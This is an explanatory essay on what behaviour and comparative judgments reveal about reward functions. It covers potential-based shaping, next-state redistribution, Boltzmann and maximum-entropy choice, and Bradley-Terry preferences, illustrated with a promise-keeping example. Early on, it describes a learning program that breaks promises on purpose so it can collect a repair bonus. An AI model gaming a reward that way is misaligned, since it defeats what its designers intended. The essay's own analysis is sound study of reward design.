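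A judge who rules on every describable case reveals more, however. In one such case the woman is ill and cannot help, so she can only telephone or not turn up. The verdict there ranks the two options that the original verdict left unranked, provided that removing the best option does not change their ranking. Removing an option can change a ranking, as with the polite guest, who may take the medium slice of cake only while a bigger one is on the plate. Even if the ranking stays the same, the verdict gives only an order, so it fits both a theory on which leaving the friend waiting is slightly worse than telephoning and one on which it is far worse.

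## Moving value between acts and outcomes

The act reward is the outcome reward with its value moved one step earlier, so both give the woman a margin of 5 for keeping her promise. Researchers worked out the rules for such moves while trying to speed up learning. A program rewarded only at the end of a long task can take a long time to find out which early steps helped, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In the Brown University slides, a program learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. If its only reward is a penalty for crashing, it rates all other positions equally until the effect of the penalty spreads back to earlier ones. With an extra reward for keeping the pole near upright, it learns much sooner that tipping is bad.

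Extra rewards can also backfire. Suppose a designer gives a program a bonus of 5 whenever it wins back a friend's trust, but no penalty for losing it. The program may learn to break promises so that it can make up for them and collect the bonus each time. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses of the wrong form, and identifies a form that never changes which policies are optimal.

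### Potential shaping

The designer first gives each state a number, called its potential, and writes $\Phi(s)$ for the potential of state $s$. The new reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to her reward and subtracts the full potential of the state she leaves. Suppose having a friend's trust has a potential of 5, lacking it has a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Winning trust back then adds 4.5 and losing it subtracts 5, so the agent no longer gains by breaking promises in order to repair them.

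To see why this is safe in general, add up the extra rewards over the first $n$ steps of any course of events:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The extra rewards form a telescoping sum. The agent gains the potential of each intermediate state when she enters it and loses it when she leaves, and both amounts carry the same discount, so they cancel. After $n$ steps, only $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains. As $n$ grows, $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero, and the potentials are bounded because there are finitely many states, so the first term vanishes. In the long run, the extra rewards therefore add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent started and not on anything she did.

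Every policy's value from a given state therefore falls by that state's potential. The Q-values of all actions in the state fall by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change. Skalse and colleagues report that Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for optimal policies and noticed that it extends easily to all policies. The proof doesn't use the transition function, so the result also holds in every environment with the same states and discount factor.

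In the promise example, a potential of 10 on "trust kept" and 0 on every other state turns the outcome reward into the act reward. The reward for keeping the promise rises from 0 to 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the reward for leaving "trust kept" falls from 10 to 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The rewards for breaking the promise and for leaving "trust lost" stay at 4 and 0.

The potential on "trust kept" can be any number $p$, not just 10. Keeping the promise then gives a reward of $0.9p$, and leaving "trust kept" gives $10-p$. If $p$ is 5, she gets 4.5 for the act and 5 for the trust, so she seems to care about both. If $p$ is 20, she gets 18 for the act and loses 10 in the next state, so she seems to love being honorable but find being trusted a burden. The total discounted value of keeping the promise is 9 in every case.

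Potentials can also turn a pleasure into a pain. Suppose each state's potential is its value under the outcome reward, which is 9 for "promise due" and 10 for "trust kept". Then the reward is 0 for keeping the promise, 4 − 9 = −5 for breaking it, and 0 for everything afterwards. A woman with these rewards acts only from guilt, like the one in the earlier table, but the size of her pang is 5 instead of 1. The Brown slides recommend potentials close to these values because the agent can then see which action is best from its immediate reward, which leaves almost nothing to learn. A badly chosen potential can slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy.

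Watching two such people learn may not be enough to tell them apart. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner who receives shaping rewards with one who receives only the original rewards but starts with higher or lower estimates of what actions are worth, set according to the potential. He proves that the two make the same updates throughout learning and that, under a broad category of policies, their behavior is indistinguishable. For example, one woman gets 9 for keeping a promise and expects nothing from being trusted, while another gets 10 from being trusted and has expected exactly that from the start. On keeping her first promise, each revises her estimate of that act towards 9. Neither revises anything when the trust arrives, because the first expected nothing and got nothing, and the second expected 10 and got it.

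### The conditions

The telescoping argument works only if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the potential added when she entered it. It fails if the potential changes in between. Suppose "trust lost" has a potential of 10 when the woman arrives and 0 by the time she leaves. She gains 9 for breaking her promise and never loses it again, so breaking is worth 13 and she should break it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of rewards that designers adjust during training, accordingly states the classical guarantee for potentials that do not vary over time.

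The same problem can arise at the end of a story, because an agent who never leaves the last state never has that state's potential subtracted. With an infinite future and a discount factor below 1, the amount left to subtract shrinks to zero. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes that when the number of steps is finite, the terminal states must have a potential of zero. The promise example meets this condition because its terminal state gives no reward and has a potential of zero. When the discount factor is 1, the original definition exempts one state from the formula, according to the lecture notes *Inverse RL*.

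The discount factor in the formula must also be the agent's own. If an agent gives the next step a weight of only 0.3, keeping is worth 3 under the outcome reward, less than the 4 she gets for breaking, but it is still worth 9 under the act reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, potentials are the only safe change apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant. For any extra reward of another form, there is some transition function and some original reward for which adding it changes the best behavior.

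For example, suppose the extra reward is 6 for breaking a promise and 0 for anything else. If keeping and breaking the promise both lead to the same state, and the original reward is 5 for keeping and 0 for breaking, the extra reward makes breaking the better choice. An extra reward derived from a potential could not do this, because it depends only on the states at the start and end of a step and would add the same amount to both actions. An extra reward that ignores actions can still change the best choice if it adds more along one route between two states than along another, and the agent has to choose between those routes.

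The converse applies only to extra rewards that must be safe in every environment and for every original reward. If we already know the environment and the original reward, many other changes are harmless. For example, under the outcome reward, adding 3 for breaking the promise raises the value of breaking it from 4 to 7, which is still less than the 9 for keeping it.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) covers the case in between, where the environment is fixed but the original reward could be anything. An extra reward is then safe, meaning that adding it never changes which policies are optimal, exactly when all policies earn the same total from it. If the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. A safe extra reward must keep every policy optimal, so all policies must earn the same total from it. Conversely, if all policies earn the same total from it, adding it changes every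 policy's total by the same amount and preserves their order.

Every potential passes this test. In the promise example, a bonus of 100 for keeping the promise and losing the friend's trust anyway also passes. No potential can produce that bonus, because it would have to give the same bonus for breaking the promise and losing the friend's trust. The bonus passes because keeping a promise never leads to lost trust in this environment, so she never receives it.

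### Next-state redistribution

Skalse and Abate call the second kind of change S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. Two reward functions differ by next-state redistribution if, for every state and action, they have the same expected reward under the environment's transition function:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_1(s,a,S')\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big].$$

The agent chooses an action, and the environment determines the next state. She can compare actions only by what they bring on average, so her choices don't depend on how an action's reward is divided among its possible results.

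Suppose a friend hears about a kept promise only four times in five, so keeping it leads to trust with probability 0.8. One woman gets a reward of 9 for keeping the promise whatever happens. Another gets 11.25 if trust follows and nothing if it doesn't. Since 0.8 × 11.25 = 9, the two always make the same choice, and an observer can't tell them apart even after seeing trust fail many times.

A step with zero probability contributes nothing to the average, so its reward can be any number. The act reward and the reshaped outcome reward differ on such steps, and the table includes two that never happen in the original example.

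| Step | Outcome reward | Outcome reward after shaping | Act reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, and trust follows | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Break, and trust is lost | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Keep, but trust is lost (never happens) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Break, but trust survives (never happens) | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Leave "trust kept" | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave "trust lost" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shaping alone rewards the woman for ending up trusted, however she gets there. If she could break her promise and still be trusted, she would get 4 for breaking it and 9 for the trust. The act reward gives her 9 for keeping her word even if her friend stops trusting her, and only 4 for breaking it even if her friend never finds out. Turning the outcome reward into the act reward therefore takes shaping and then a redistribution. The redistribution changes only the two rows for steps that never happen in this world, so her behavior gives no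 evidence about them.

Many researchers never meet redistribution as a separate change because they assume that reward depends only on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain what happens under that assumption. Redistribution by itself can no longer change anything, and shaping by itself works only if all states have the same potential. But the two together still allow any potential, in the averaged form

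$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')]-\Phi(s).$$

The ambiguity is as large as before, but a single step now hides both changes. An observer who writes down "9 for keeping" does not distinguish the woman rewarded for the act from the one rewarded when the act earns trust.

### Which rewards rank every policy alike

In the same 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that, for a given environment and discount factor, two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, next-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

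One way to prove it starts by counting how often a policy takes each possible step, weighting later steps less according to the discount factor. The policy's total reward is the sum of each step's count times its reward, so it is a linear function of the counts. The lists of counts that policies can produce form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two such lists is also achievable. If two linear functions rank the points of a convex set in the same order, then on that set one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So once we rescale one reward function, the difference $F$ between the two gives every policy the same total.

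Let $V_F(s)$ be the expected discounted total that $F$ gives from state $s$ onwards, which is the same whatever the agent does. An action's expected immediate reward under $F$, plus the expected discounted total afterwards, must equal $V_F(s)$, so that immediate reward is $V_F(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_F(S')]$. With $\Phi=-V_F$, this is the shaping formula averaged over next states. Subtracting the shaping term from $F$ leaves a remainder that averages to zero for every action, so the remainder is a redistribution.

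Adding the same constant to the reward at every step is a case of shaping. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of −10 on every state adds 1 to each step's reward. The theorem therefore covers the positive affine transformations used in utility theory, which multiply by a positive constant and add any constant.

With only two actions, all reward functions that make keeping the better one rank policies the same way, so the theorem must connect them, and it does. Multiplying the reward with the pang worth 1 by 5 gives the reward with the pang worth 5, which differs from the outcome reward only by shaping. With a third action, some reward functions are no longer connected, including those of the two women who disagreed about cancelling on a friend. Shaping adds the same number to the values of helping, cancelling and not turning up, and scaling multiplies the gaps between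 them by the same positive number, so neither can move cancelling from above not turning up to below it. The first woman's ranking of policies also determines that cancelling, which is worth 6 to her, lies two-fifths of the way from not turning up (4) to helping (9).

To check whether two different-looking reward functions are related in these ways, Skalse and Abate convert each to a standard form. They pick any policy, work out the value $V^\pi$ of each state under it, and replace each reward with the expected reward, minus the value of the present state, plus the expected discounted value of the next state. If the policy is "always keep", the outcome reward gives values of 9 for "promise due" and 10 for "trust kept", while the act reward gives 9 and 0. Both reduce to 0 for keeping, −5 for breaking and 0 for everything afterwards. Dividing each standard form by a measure of its size removes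 any difference of scale. The distance in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) is built from forms like these, and is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike.

The standard form is a convention, like the conventions for choosing one reward function from a class. With "always break" as the policy, both rewards would reduce to just a bonus of 5 for keeping. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* represents the potential as a neural network and uses the same freedom to search for the version of a learned reward that is easiest for people to read. This is convenient for someone who wants to understand an agent, but a little worrying, because the more readable version may describe a different motive.

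The theorem applies to one environment at a time. Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions can rank policies alike in every environment even when they differ by more than shaping and scaling. In a version of their counterexample, one woman gets 1 for keeping a promise when trust follows and 0.5 when it doesn't. Another gets 0.5 when trust follows and 1 when it doesn't, and neither gets anything for any other step. No combination of shaping and scaling turns one reward function into the other. But in any environment, both women want to keep as many promises as they can, as early as they can, so they rank every policy the same way. This is consistent with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, which covers only extra rewards that are safe whatever the original reward was. Changing the first woman's reward to the second's is safe only because neither of them cares about anything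 else.

### Caring about the act or its result

These results suggest that someone's conduct in a single setting can't show whether she values an act for itself or for its result. This moral interpretation goes beyond the papers. Ng and colleagues were concerned with training computer programs, and Skalse and Abate remark only that "there can be multiple different reasons for doing something", without applying their theorem to moral motives.

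Shaping and redistribution have different consequences under this interpretation. Shaping alone changes only whether someone who cares about trust gets her reward when she wins her friend's trust or later, when she benefits from it. It does not turn her into someone who cares about keeping her word. A person rewarded at the earlier time and a person rewarded at the later time would act the same in any world with the same states and discount factor. Jamie Dreier, who regards a moral theory and its consequentialist counterpart as notational variants, would presumably regard their motives as one motive written in two ways. That seems right if motives are only whatever explains choices, but less so if they include feelings, because being satisfied on the day one earns someone's trust differs from looking forward to being trusted.

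Moving value between acts and outcomes hides a disagreement that could show up in conduct. The woman who values trust and the woman who values keeping her word agree in the original example only because keeping a promise there always brings trust and breaking it always loses trust. They would act differently over the promise to the dying man, which nobody else knows about.

How much depends on redistribution is determined partly by how we describe the states. Suppose each state also records whether the woman kept her word, so that "trusted, having kept it" and "trusted, having broken it" are different states. Suppose also that the reward function gives her 10 on leaving any state in which she has kept her word, trusted or not. Shaping alone, with a potential of 10 on those states, turns this into the act reward, which gives 9 for the act of keeping, whatever follows, and nothing afterwards.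 A person who values keeping her word and a person who values *having kept* it will therefore make the same choices in every world with these states, as long as they discount the future equally.

This is close to what philosophers do when they consequentialise a theory by counting a broken promise as a bad feature of the outcome. The mathematics supports them insofar as no choice can separate the two views once the outcome includes the history of the act. It does not support the consequentialist who cares only about trust, because she agrees with the act reward only in a world where nobody gets away with breaking a promise.

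## What noisy choices reveal

A woman who never breaks a promise shows that she prefers keeping promises to breaking them, but not by how much. If she occasionally breaks one, and does so more often when less is at stake, the frequency of her lapses measures how much worse breaking a promise is for her.

The Boltzmann model makes this exact. If $\beta$ is the precision, she takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

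$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}} .$$

The denominator is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when the observer divides one probability by another. Taking logarithms gives

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)} .$$

In the promise example, keeping is worth 9 and breaking 4. With a precision of 1, the woman keeps her promise with probability $e^{9}/(e^{9}+e^{4})\approx 0.9933$, or about 148 times for every time she breaks it. An observer who knows the probabilities and the precision can take the logarithm of that ratio to get the difference in value, 5. If she always chose the more valuable option, the observer could infer only that the difference was above zero.

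Slips also rank the options she usually rejects. The two women who promised to help a friend move house, and who disagree only about cancelling, behave identically if neither ever slips. With a precision of 1, they don't:

| Value of cancelling | Helps | Cancels | Doesn't turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94.65% | 4.71% | 0.64% |
| 2 | 99.24% | 0.09% | 0.67% |

When the first woman lets her friend down, she is about seven times as likely to cancel as to stay away without a word. For the second woman, the odds are reversed.

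These margins are in units of the woman's own noise. If she doubled every reward and halved her precision, all her probabilities would stay the same, so a rate of 99.33% means a margin of 5 at a precision of 1 and a margin of 10 at a precision of 0.5. Like most researchers, Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) set the precision to 1 in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* and read all rewards in those units.

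Large margins are also hard to measure in practice. A woman with a margin of 5 breaks about one promise in 149. In a thousand promises, an observer would expect about seven lapses but could easily see four or ten, giving margin estimates of 5.5 or 4.6. With a margin of 10 she breaks about one promise in 22,000, which is more promises than most people make in a lifetime, so her record looks the same as that of someone with a margin of 1,000. The theorems avoid this by assuming that the observer knows every probability exactly and that none of them is zero.

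### Anticipating one's own noise

The Boltzmann agent is a little inconsistent. She slips today, but the Q-values behind her choice assume that she will choose perfectly from tomorrow on. The maximum-causal-entropy agent takes her future noise into account. Her bonus for randomness at each step is a weight $\alpha$ times the entropy of her choice, $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is zero when she is certain what to do and largest when she is equally likely to do anything. Her choice probabilities have the same exponential form,

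$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q_\alpha(s,a')/\alpha}},\qquad Q_\alpha(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V_\alpha(S')\big],$$

but the value of a state is no longer the value of its best action. It is

$$V_\alpha(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha},$$

which is larger than the maximum whenever there is more than one action, by at most $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the number of actions.

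The two models differ once the agent has a later choice to make. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and "trust kept" offers two ways of enjoying the friendship, each worth 10. The state is still worth 10 to the Boltzmann agent, but it is worth $10+\log 2\approx 10.69$ to the maximum-causal-entropy agent. Keeping the promise is therefore worth 9.62 to the second agent, and she keeps it 99.64% of the time.

The economists' reading, in which passing circumstances sway her, gives the same figures. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two readings are equivalent. If the circumstances follow the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the exponential formula gives the chance that an option comes out best, and the expected value of the best option is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials.

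### What stays hidden

Economists' work on what such choices leave undetermined grew out of John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines. According to Kang, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities essentially only when they differ by a potential. In 2021 Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for agents with an entropy bonus.

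One short argument covers both noise models. Suppose two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, produce the same probabilities in every state. The logarithms of the probability ratios then give the same gaps between actions, so within each state all the Q-values differ by a single number, which we can call $\Phi(s)$:

$$Q_2(s,a)=Q_1(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

Subtracting a number from every Q-value in a state lowers the maximum by that number, and it lowers the logarithm of the sum by the same amount. So in either model $V_2(s)=V_1(s)-\Phi(s)$. An action's expected immediate reward is what remains of its Q-value after removing the discounted value of the next state, which gives

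$$\mathbb{E}[R_2(s,a,S')]=Q_2(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_2(S')]=\mathbb{E}[R_1(s,a,S')]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')]-\Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping, averaged over next states. Conversely, if two reward functions differ in this way, $Q_1-\Phi$ satisfies the equation that defines the Q-values of $R_2$. That equation has only one solution, because discounting brings any two candidates closer together each time the equation is applied. So $Q_2 = Q_1-\Phi$, and both reward functions give the same gaps between actions' Q-values and the same choice probabilities.

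The argument fixes only the average reward of each action, not how that reward is spread over the action's possible results. Accordingly, Skalse and Abate, who let reward depend on the next state, prove that both Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy choices identify the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution. These changes turn the outcome reward into the act reward, so no number of lapses will distinguish the two.

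Cao and colleagues put the result in a form that shows what is missing. Choose any number $V(s)$ for each state, and exactly one reward function on states and actions has those state values and produces the observed policy:

$$R(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S')].$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ free. In the promise example there are four unknown rewards and the policy supplies one number, the margin of 5, so three state values stay free. If the person never slips, the margin is free too, which makes four.

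The missing numbers measure how good it is to be in each state. A woman who gets −50 for keeping her promise and −55 for breaking it keeps 99.33% of her promises, like the woman who gets 9 and 4. Choices show how a person compares the options within a situation, but not whether she is glad to be in it.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theorem to continuous states and actions, for decisions with a fixed number of steps. In this setting, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes on sets of possibilities that have probability zero. Suppose the woman has promised to repay a loan and may repay any amount. Each exact amount has probability zero, so a large reward for repaying precisely half would never show in her conduct.

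The continuous case also shows that the modeller has to assume what counts as an even spread of choices, which is easy to miss with a short list of actions. An agent who doesn't care how much she repays spreads her choices evenly, but an even spread over pounds is not even over the logarithm of pounds. The same repayments therefore imply different rewards depending on which spread the modeller treats as even.

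### Which uses the ambiguity spoils

A source of data sorts reward functions into groups whose members all predict the same data. Skalse and Abate point out that a use for the reward also sorts them into groups. If the use is computing the best policy, for instance, reward functions with the same best policy are interchangeable. The ambiguity of the data does not matter for a use if all reward functions that predict the same data are interchangeable for that use, because an algorithm can then return any of them.

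Here is how some questions about the woman fare, supposing that the observer knows the precision and sees every option that a perfect chooser finds best:

| Question | If she never slips | If she slips in the assumed way |
|---|---|---|
| What is her best policy here? | Settled | Settled |
| Is cancelling better for her than not turning up? | Usually open | Settled |
| By how much does she prefer keeping to breaking? | Open | Settled |
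| Does she value the act or the trust? | Open | Open |
| Is she glad to be in this situation? | Open | Open |

Skalse and Abate prove that every reward function consistent with Boltzmann or maximum-causal-entropy choices ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward function, provided the noise model is correct and the environment stays the same. The data determine slightly more than this ranking, because doubling every reward makes mistakes rarer without changing the ranking.

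They also prove that anything computed from a source of data is at least as ambiguous about the rewards as the source itself. An observer who knows a Boltzmann agent's probabilities can work out what a flawless agent with the same rewards would do by picking the most probable actions, so the flawless agent's record can't be more informative. It is easier to infer the rewards of an agent who makes mistakes than of one who doesn't, provided that the mistakes follow the assumed pattern.

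### A reward that restates the choices

If every state value in the formula of Cao and colleagues is zero, the reward is $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of the choice probability multiplied by the weight on entropy. Every group of indistinguishable rewards therefore contains a reward of this form. For the woman with the promise, it is −0.0067 for keeping, −5.0067 for breaking, and 0 for everything afterwards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call such rewards myopic. Because every state has a value of zero, the agent's choices depend only on the immediate reward.

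Van der Laan and colleagues show that the myopic reward gives the right differences in value between policies even when the true reward is unknown. Under the outcome reward, always keeping is worth 9 and always breaking is worth 4. Under the myopic reward they are worth −0.0067 and −5.0067, so the difference is still 5. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, which leaves the differences unchanged. The myopic reward is therefore enough for an economist who wants to know how much worse off a person would be, by that person's own standards, if they behaved differently.

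This reward does not explain the woman's conduct. It attributes her breaking about one promise in 149 to a reward of −5.0067 for breaking one, but that number is just the logarithm of the rate at which she breaks them. A reward can be constructed in the same way for any conduct. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the candidate rewards are the logarithms of candidate policies, a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning is the same optimisation problem as fitting a policy directly to the record. Searching among these rewards therefore amounts to copying the behaviour.

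The moral equivalent of the myopic reward is Dietrich and List's ranking that puts every permitted option above every forbidden one, and so only restates the verdicts. The myopic reward could still be true. The woman who acts only from guilt, with a pang of 5, has almost exactly this reward. But a myopic reward would fit equally well if she kept half her promises or none, so its fit is no evidence that she acts from guilt.

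### Setting one reward to zero

Economists usually get a single answer by normalising the reward of one action in each state, the anchor, to zero. Magnac and Thesmar proved that the choice probabilities, the transition function and the discount factor then determine every other reward.

The example illustrates the steps of Kang's proof, with a precision of 1 and "break" as the anchor in "promise due". The states after the promise have only one action each, so those actions are anchors too, and both states are worth 0. Breaking therefore has a Q-value of 0. The choice probabilities imply that keeping is worth 5 more, so its Q-value is 5, and since the state that follows is worth 0, the reward for keeping is also 5. In larger problems, the anchors' rewards and probabilities give a linear equation for the values of all the states, which has a single solution because of discounting.

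Using "keep" as the anchor gives a different answer. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a wider family of conventions, each fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy, such as choosing by coin toss.

| Convention for "promise due" | Keep | Break | Leave "trust kept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking gives 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping gives 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| A coin toss gives 0 on average | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

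The first row seems to describe a woman who enjoys keeping her word, the second a woman who dreads breaking it, and the third someone in between. All three descriptions come from the same record, and the analyst introduced the differences between them.

Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", because any pattern of noisy choice in a given environment fits some reward that obeys it. That is right about conduct, but the anchor does restrict what we can describe someone as valuing. In the example, all three conventions assign zero reward to leaving "trust kept", since that state has only one action. They therefore rule out the outcome reward, and with it the possibility that she cares about being trusted, before any of her choices are observed.

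Analysts sometimes have a reason to set an option's reward to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that an outside option, such as buying nothing, may reasonably count as having no immediate reward. This is then a claim about the world, which needs support from something other than the choices. Cao and colleagues show that a second, sufficiently different environment can provide this support, because it can determine the reward up to a constant.

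### Confidence and hesitation

Verdicts can also come in degrees. A judge can say how sure she is, or an experimenter can give her similar cases on different days and count how often she changes her mind. None of the papers on rewards discusses such evidence, but their reasoning suggests what it could add.

The Stoic, who thinks all wrong acts equally wrong, and his neighbour, who thinks cancelling on a friend is less wrong than leaving her on the pavement, both say that the woman should help with the move. If their mistaken verdicts followed the Boltzmann formula, the Stoic would pick the two wrong answers equally often, while the neighbour's mistakes would mostly be cancelling. Their errors would therefore reveal a disagreement that doesn't show in their considered verdicts. But errors could not distinguish a trust theory from a fidelity theory that gave keeping the promise the same margin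 over breaking it, since both would predict the same error rate.

All this depends on the judge being less sure exactly when less is at stake, and people don't seem to work that way. Many people are certain that it is wrong to pocket a colleague's pen, but think it hardly matters. The same people may be only 70% sure that it is wrong to kill animals for food, but think that if it is wrong, it is very wrong. An observer who applied a single precision to both judgments would conclude that they take the pen more seriously. Confidence depends on how good the reasons seem as well as how grave the wrong would be, and the Boltzmann formula cannot separate the two.

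We can't detect the error from the record of choices either. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function. So whatever pattern of hesitation a judge shows in a fixed set of cases, some moral weights will fit it perfectly, even if the Boltzmann formula misdescribes how she hesitates.

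## What comparative judgments reveal

An observer can also ask the woman, or anyone else, which of two courses of events is better, instead of watching what she does. Such judgments are closer than conduct to the evidence moral philosophers use, because most of their verdicts concern described cases in which the person judging has no choice to make. Machine learning researchers collect similar judgments to train language models, the software behind chatbots. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the replies. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

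The standard model of such judgments is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $G(A)$ for the total discounted reward of a course of events $A$. A judge with precision $\beta$ prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\beta G(A)}}{e^{\beta G(A)}+e^{\beta G(B)}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with two courses of events in place of an agent's actions. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives

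$$G(A)-G(B)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{1-P(A\succ B)},$$

so the judge's answers reveal the difference between the two totals but not the totals themselves. Adding 100 to every total would change none of her answers. As with noisy choices, the size of the difference depends on the precision that the observer assumes.

### Whole histories and fragments

Suppose the woman herself judges, with a precision of 1, whether it is better to keep the promise or break it, counting everything that follows. The two histories are worth 9 and 4 under both rewards, so her answer adds nothing to what her lapses already showed. Questions about parts of a history are more informative.

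| Comparison | Outcome reward | Act reward |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history after keeping, or after breaking | 9 against 4 | 9 against 4 |
| Only what follows "trust kept", or only what follows "trust lost" | 10 against 0 | 0 against 0 |
| The act of keeping alone, or nothing at all | 0 against 0 | 9 against 0 |

On the second question, a woman with the outcome reward picks the friendship with trust about 99.995% of the time, and a woman with the act reward picks at random. Ten answers would usually be enough to tell them apart, since a woman picking at random would choose trust all ten times in only about one of every thousand sets of ten answers.

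Skalse and colleagues call a part of a history a fragment, and they allow an empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the total reward is zero. They prove that if a judge compares all possible fragments in the Bradley-Terry way, and the observer knows her precision, the comparisons determine every reward except those of steps that can never happen. The reward for a single step is the logarithm of the odds that she prefers it to the empty fragment, divided by her precision. An observer can also tell from her comparisons, but not from her conduct, whether she is glad to be in her situation. For example, the woman who gets −50 for keeping a promise and −55 for breaking it would prefer the empty fragment to either.

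The proof requires people to judge whether keeping a promise is better than nothing happening, ignoring everything before and after. They may be unable to do this. A woman who cares only about trust should be indifferent. But if she can't help thinking of the trust that usually follows, she will treat the act as worth 9, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she values keeping her word for its own sake.

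Even perfect answers don't always show what a reward is for. If keeping a promise always wins trust, a woman who gets her 9 at the moment she wins her friend's trust gives the same answers as a woman who gets it for keeping her word, because the two rewards differ only on steps that never happen. The fragments in the table show when the reward arrives, which reveals what it is for only if the woman who cares about trust gets her reward later than the other woman.

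Comparisons of whole histories determine less about the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons determine it up to potential shaping in which all possible starting states have the same potential, and up to the rewards of steps that no history can reach. In the example, every history begins with "promise due", so the potential of "trust kept" can vary, and changing it can turn the outcome reward into the act reward. If some histories began with the friendship in "trust kept" and others in "trust lost", comparisons of whole histories would distinguish the two rewards, because they would include the comparison of 10 with 0.

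Comparisons between whole histories reveal differences in reward that conduct doesn't, because a judge, unlike an agent, can compare an action's possible results one by one. When the friend hears about a kept promise only four times in five, the woman who gets 9 for keeping it whatever happens and the woman who gets 11.25 only if trust follows always act alike. But if they compare a kept promise that earned trust with one that nobody noticed, the first woman is indifferent (9 against 9), and the second almost always prefers the promise that earned trust (11.25 against 0).

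### Rankings, lotteries and strength

As with conduct, a judge who never makes mistakes is less informative than one who makes them in the assumed way. Under the outcome reward, she ranks what follows "trust kept" first (10), then the whole history of the kept promise (9), then breaking the promise (4), then everything worth 0. If leaving "trust kept" were worth 5 instead of 10, the totals would be 5, 4.5, 4 and 0, and her ranking would be the same. Any value above 4.44 gives this ranking, and her perfect conduct gave the same bound. The ranking does show that she sees no value in the act of keeping the promise itself, because she ranks it no better or worse than nothing at all.

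This matters when chance is involved. If the friend hears about a kept promise only half the time, keeping it is worth 4.5 on average in the first case and 2.25 in the second, while breaking it is worth 4 in both. So one woman should keep the promise and the other should break it, even though they rank every history the same way.

How much a perfect ranking of fragments reveals about the reward depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues give a case in which the ranking determines the reward up to multiplication by a positive constant. In a version of this case with favours, an agent can repeatedly do a small favour worth 1 or a large one worth 1.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, two small favours in a row are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the judge ranks them equal to one large favour, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. In their opposite case, only one step has any reward,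 and any positive value for that reward fits the ranking.

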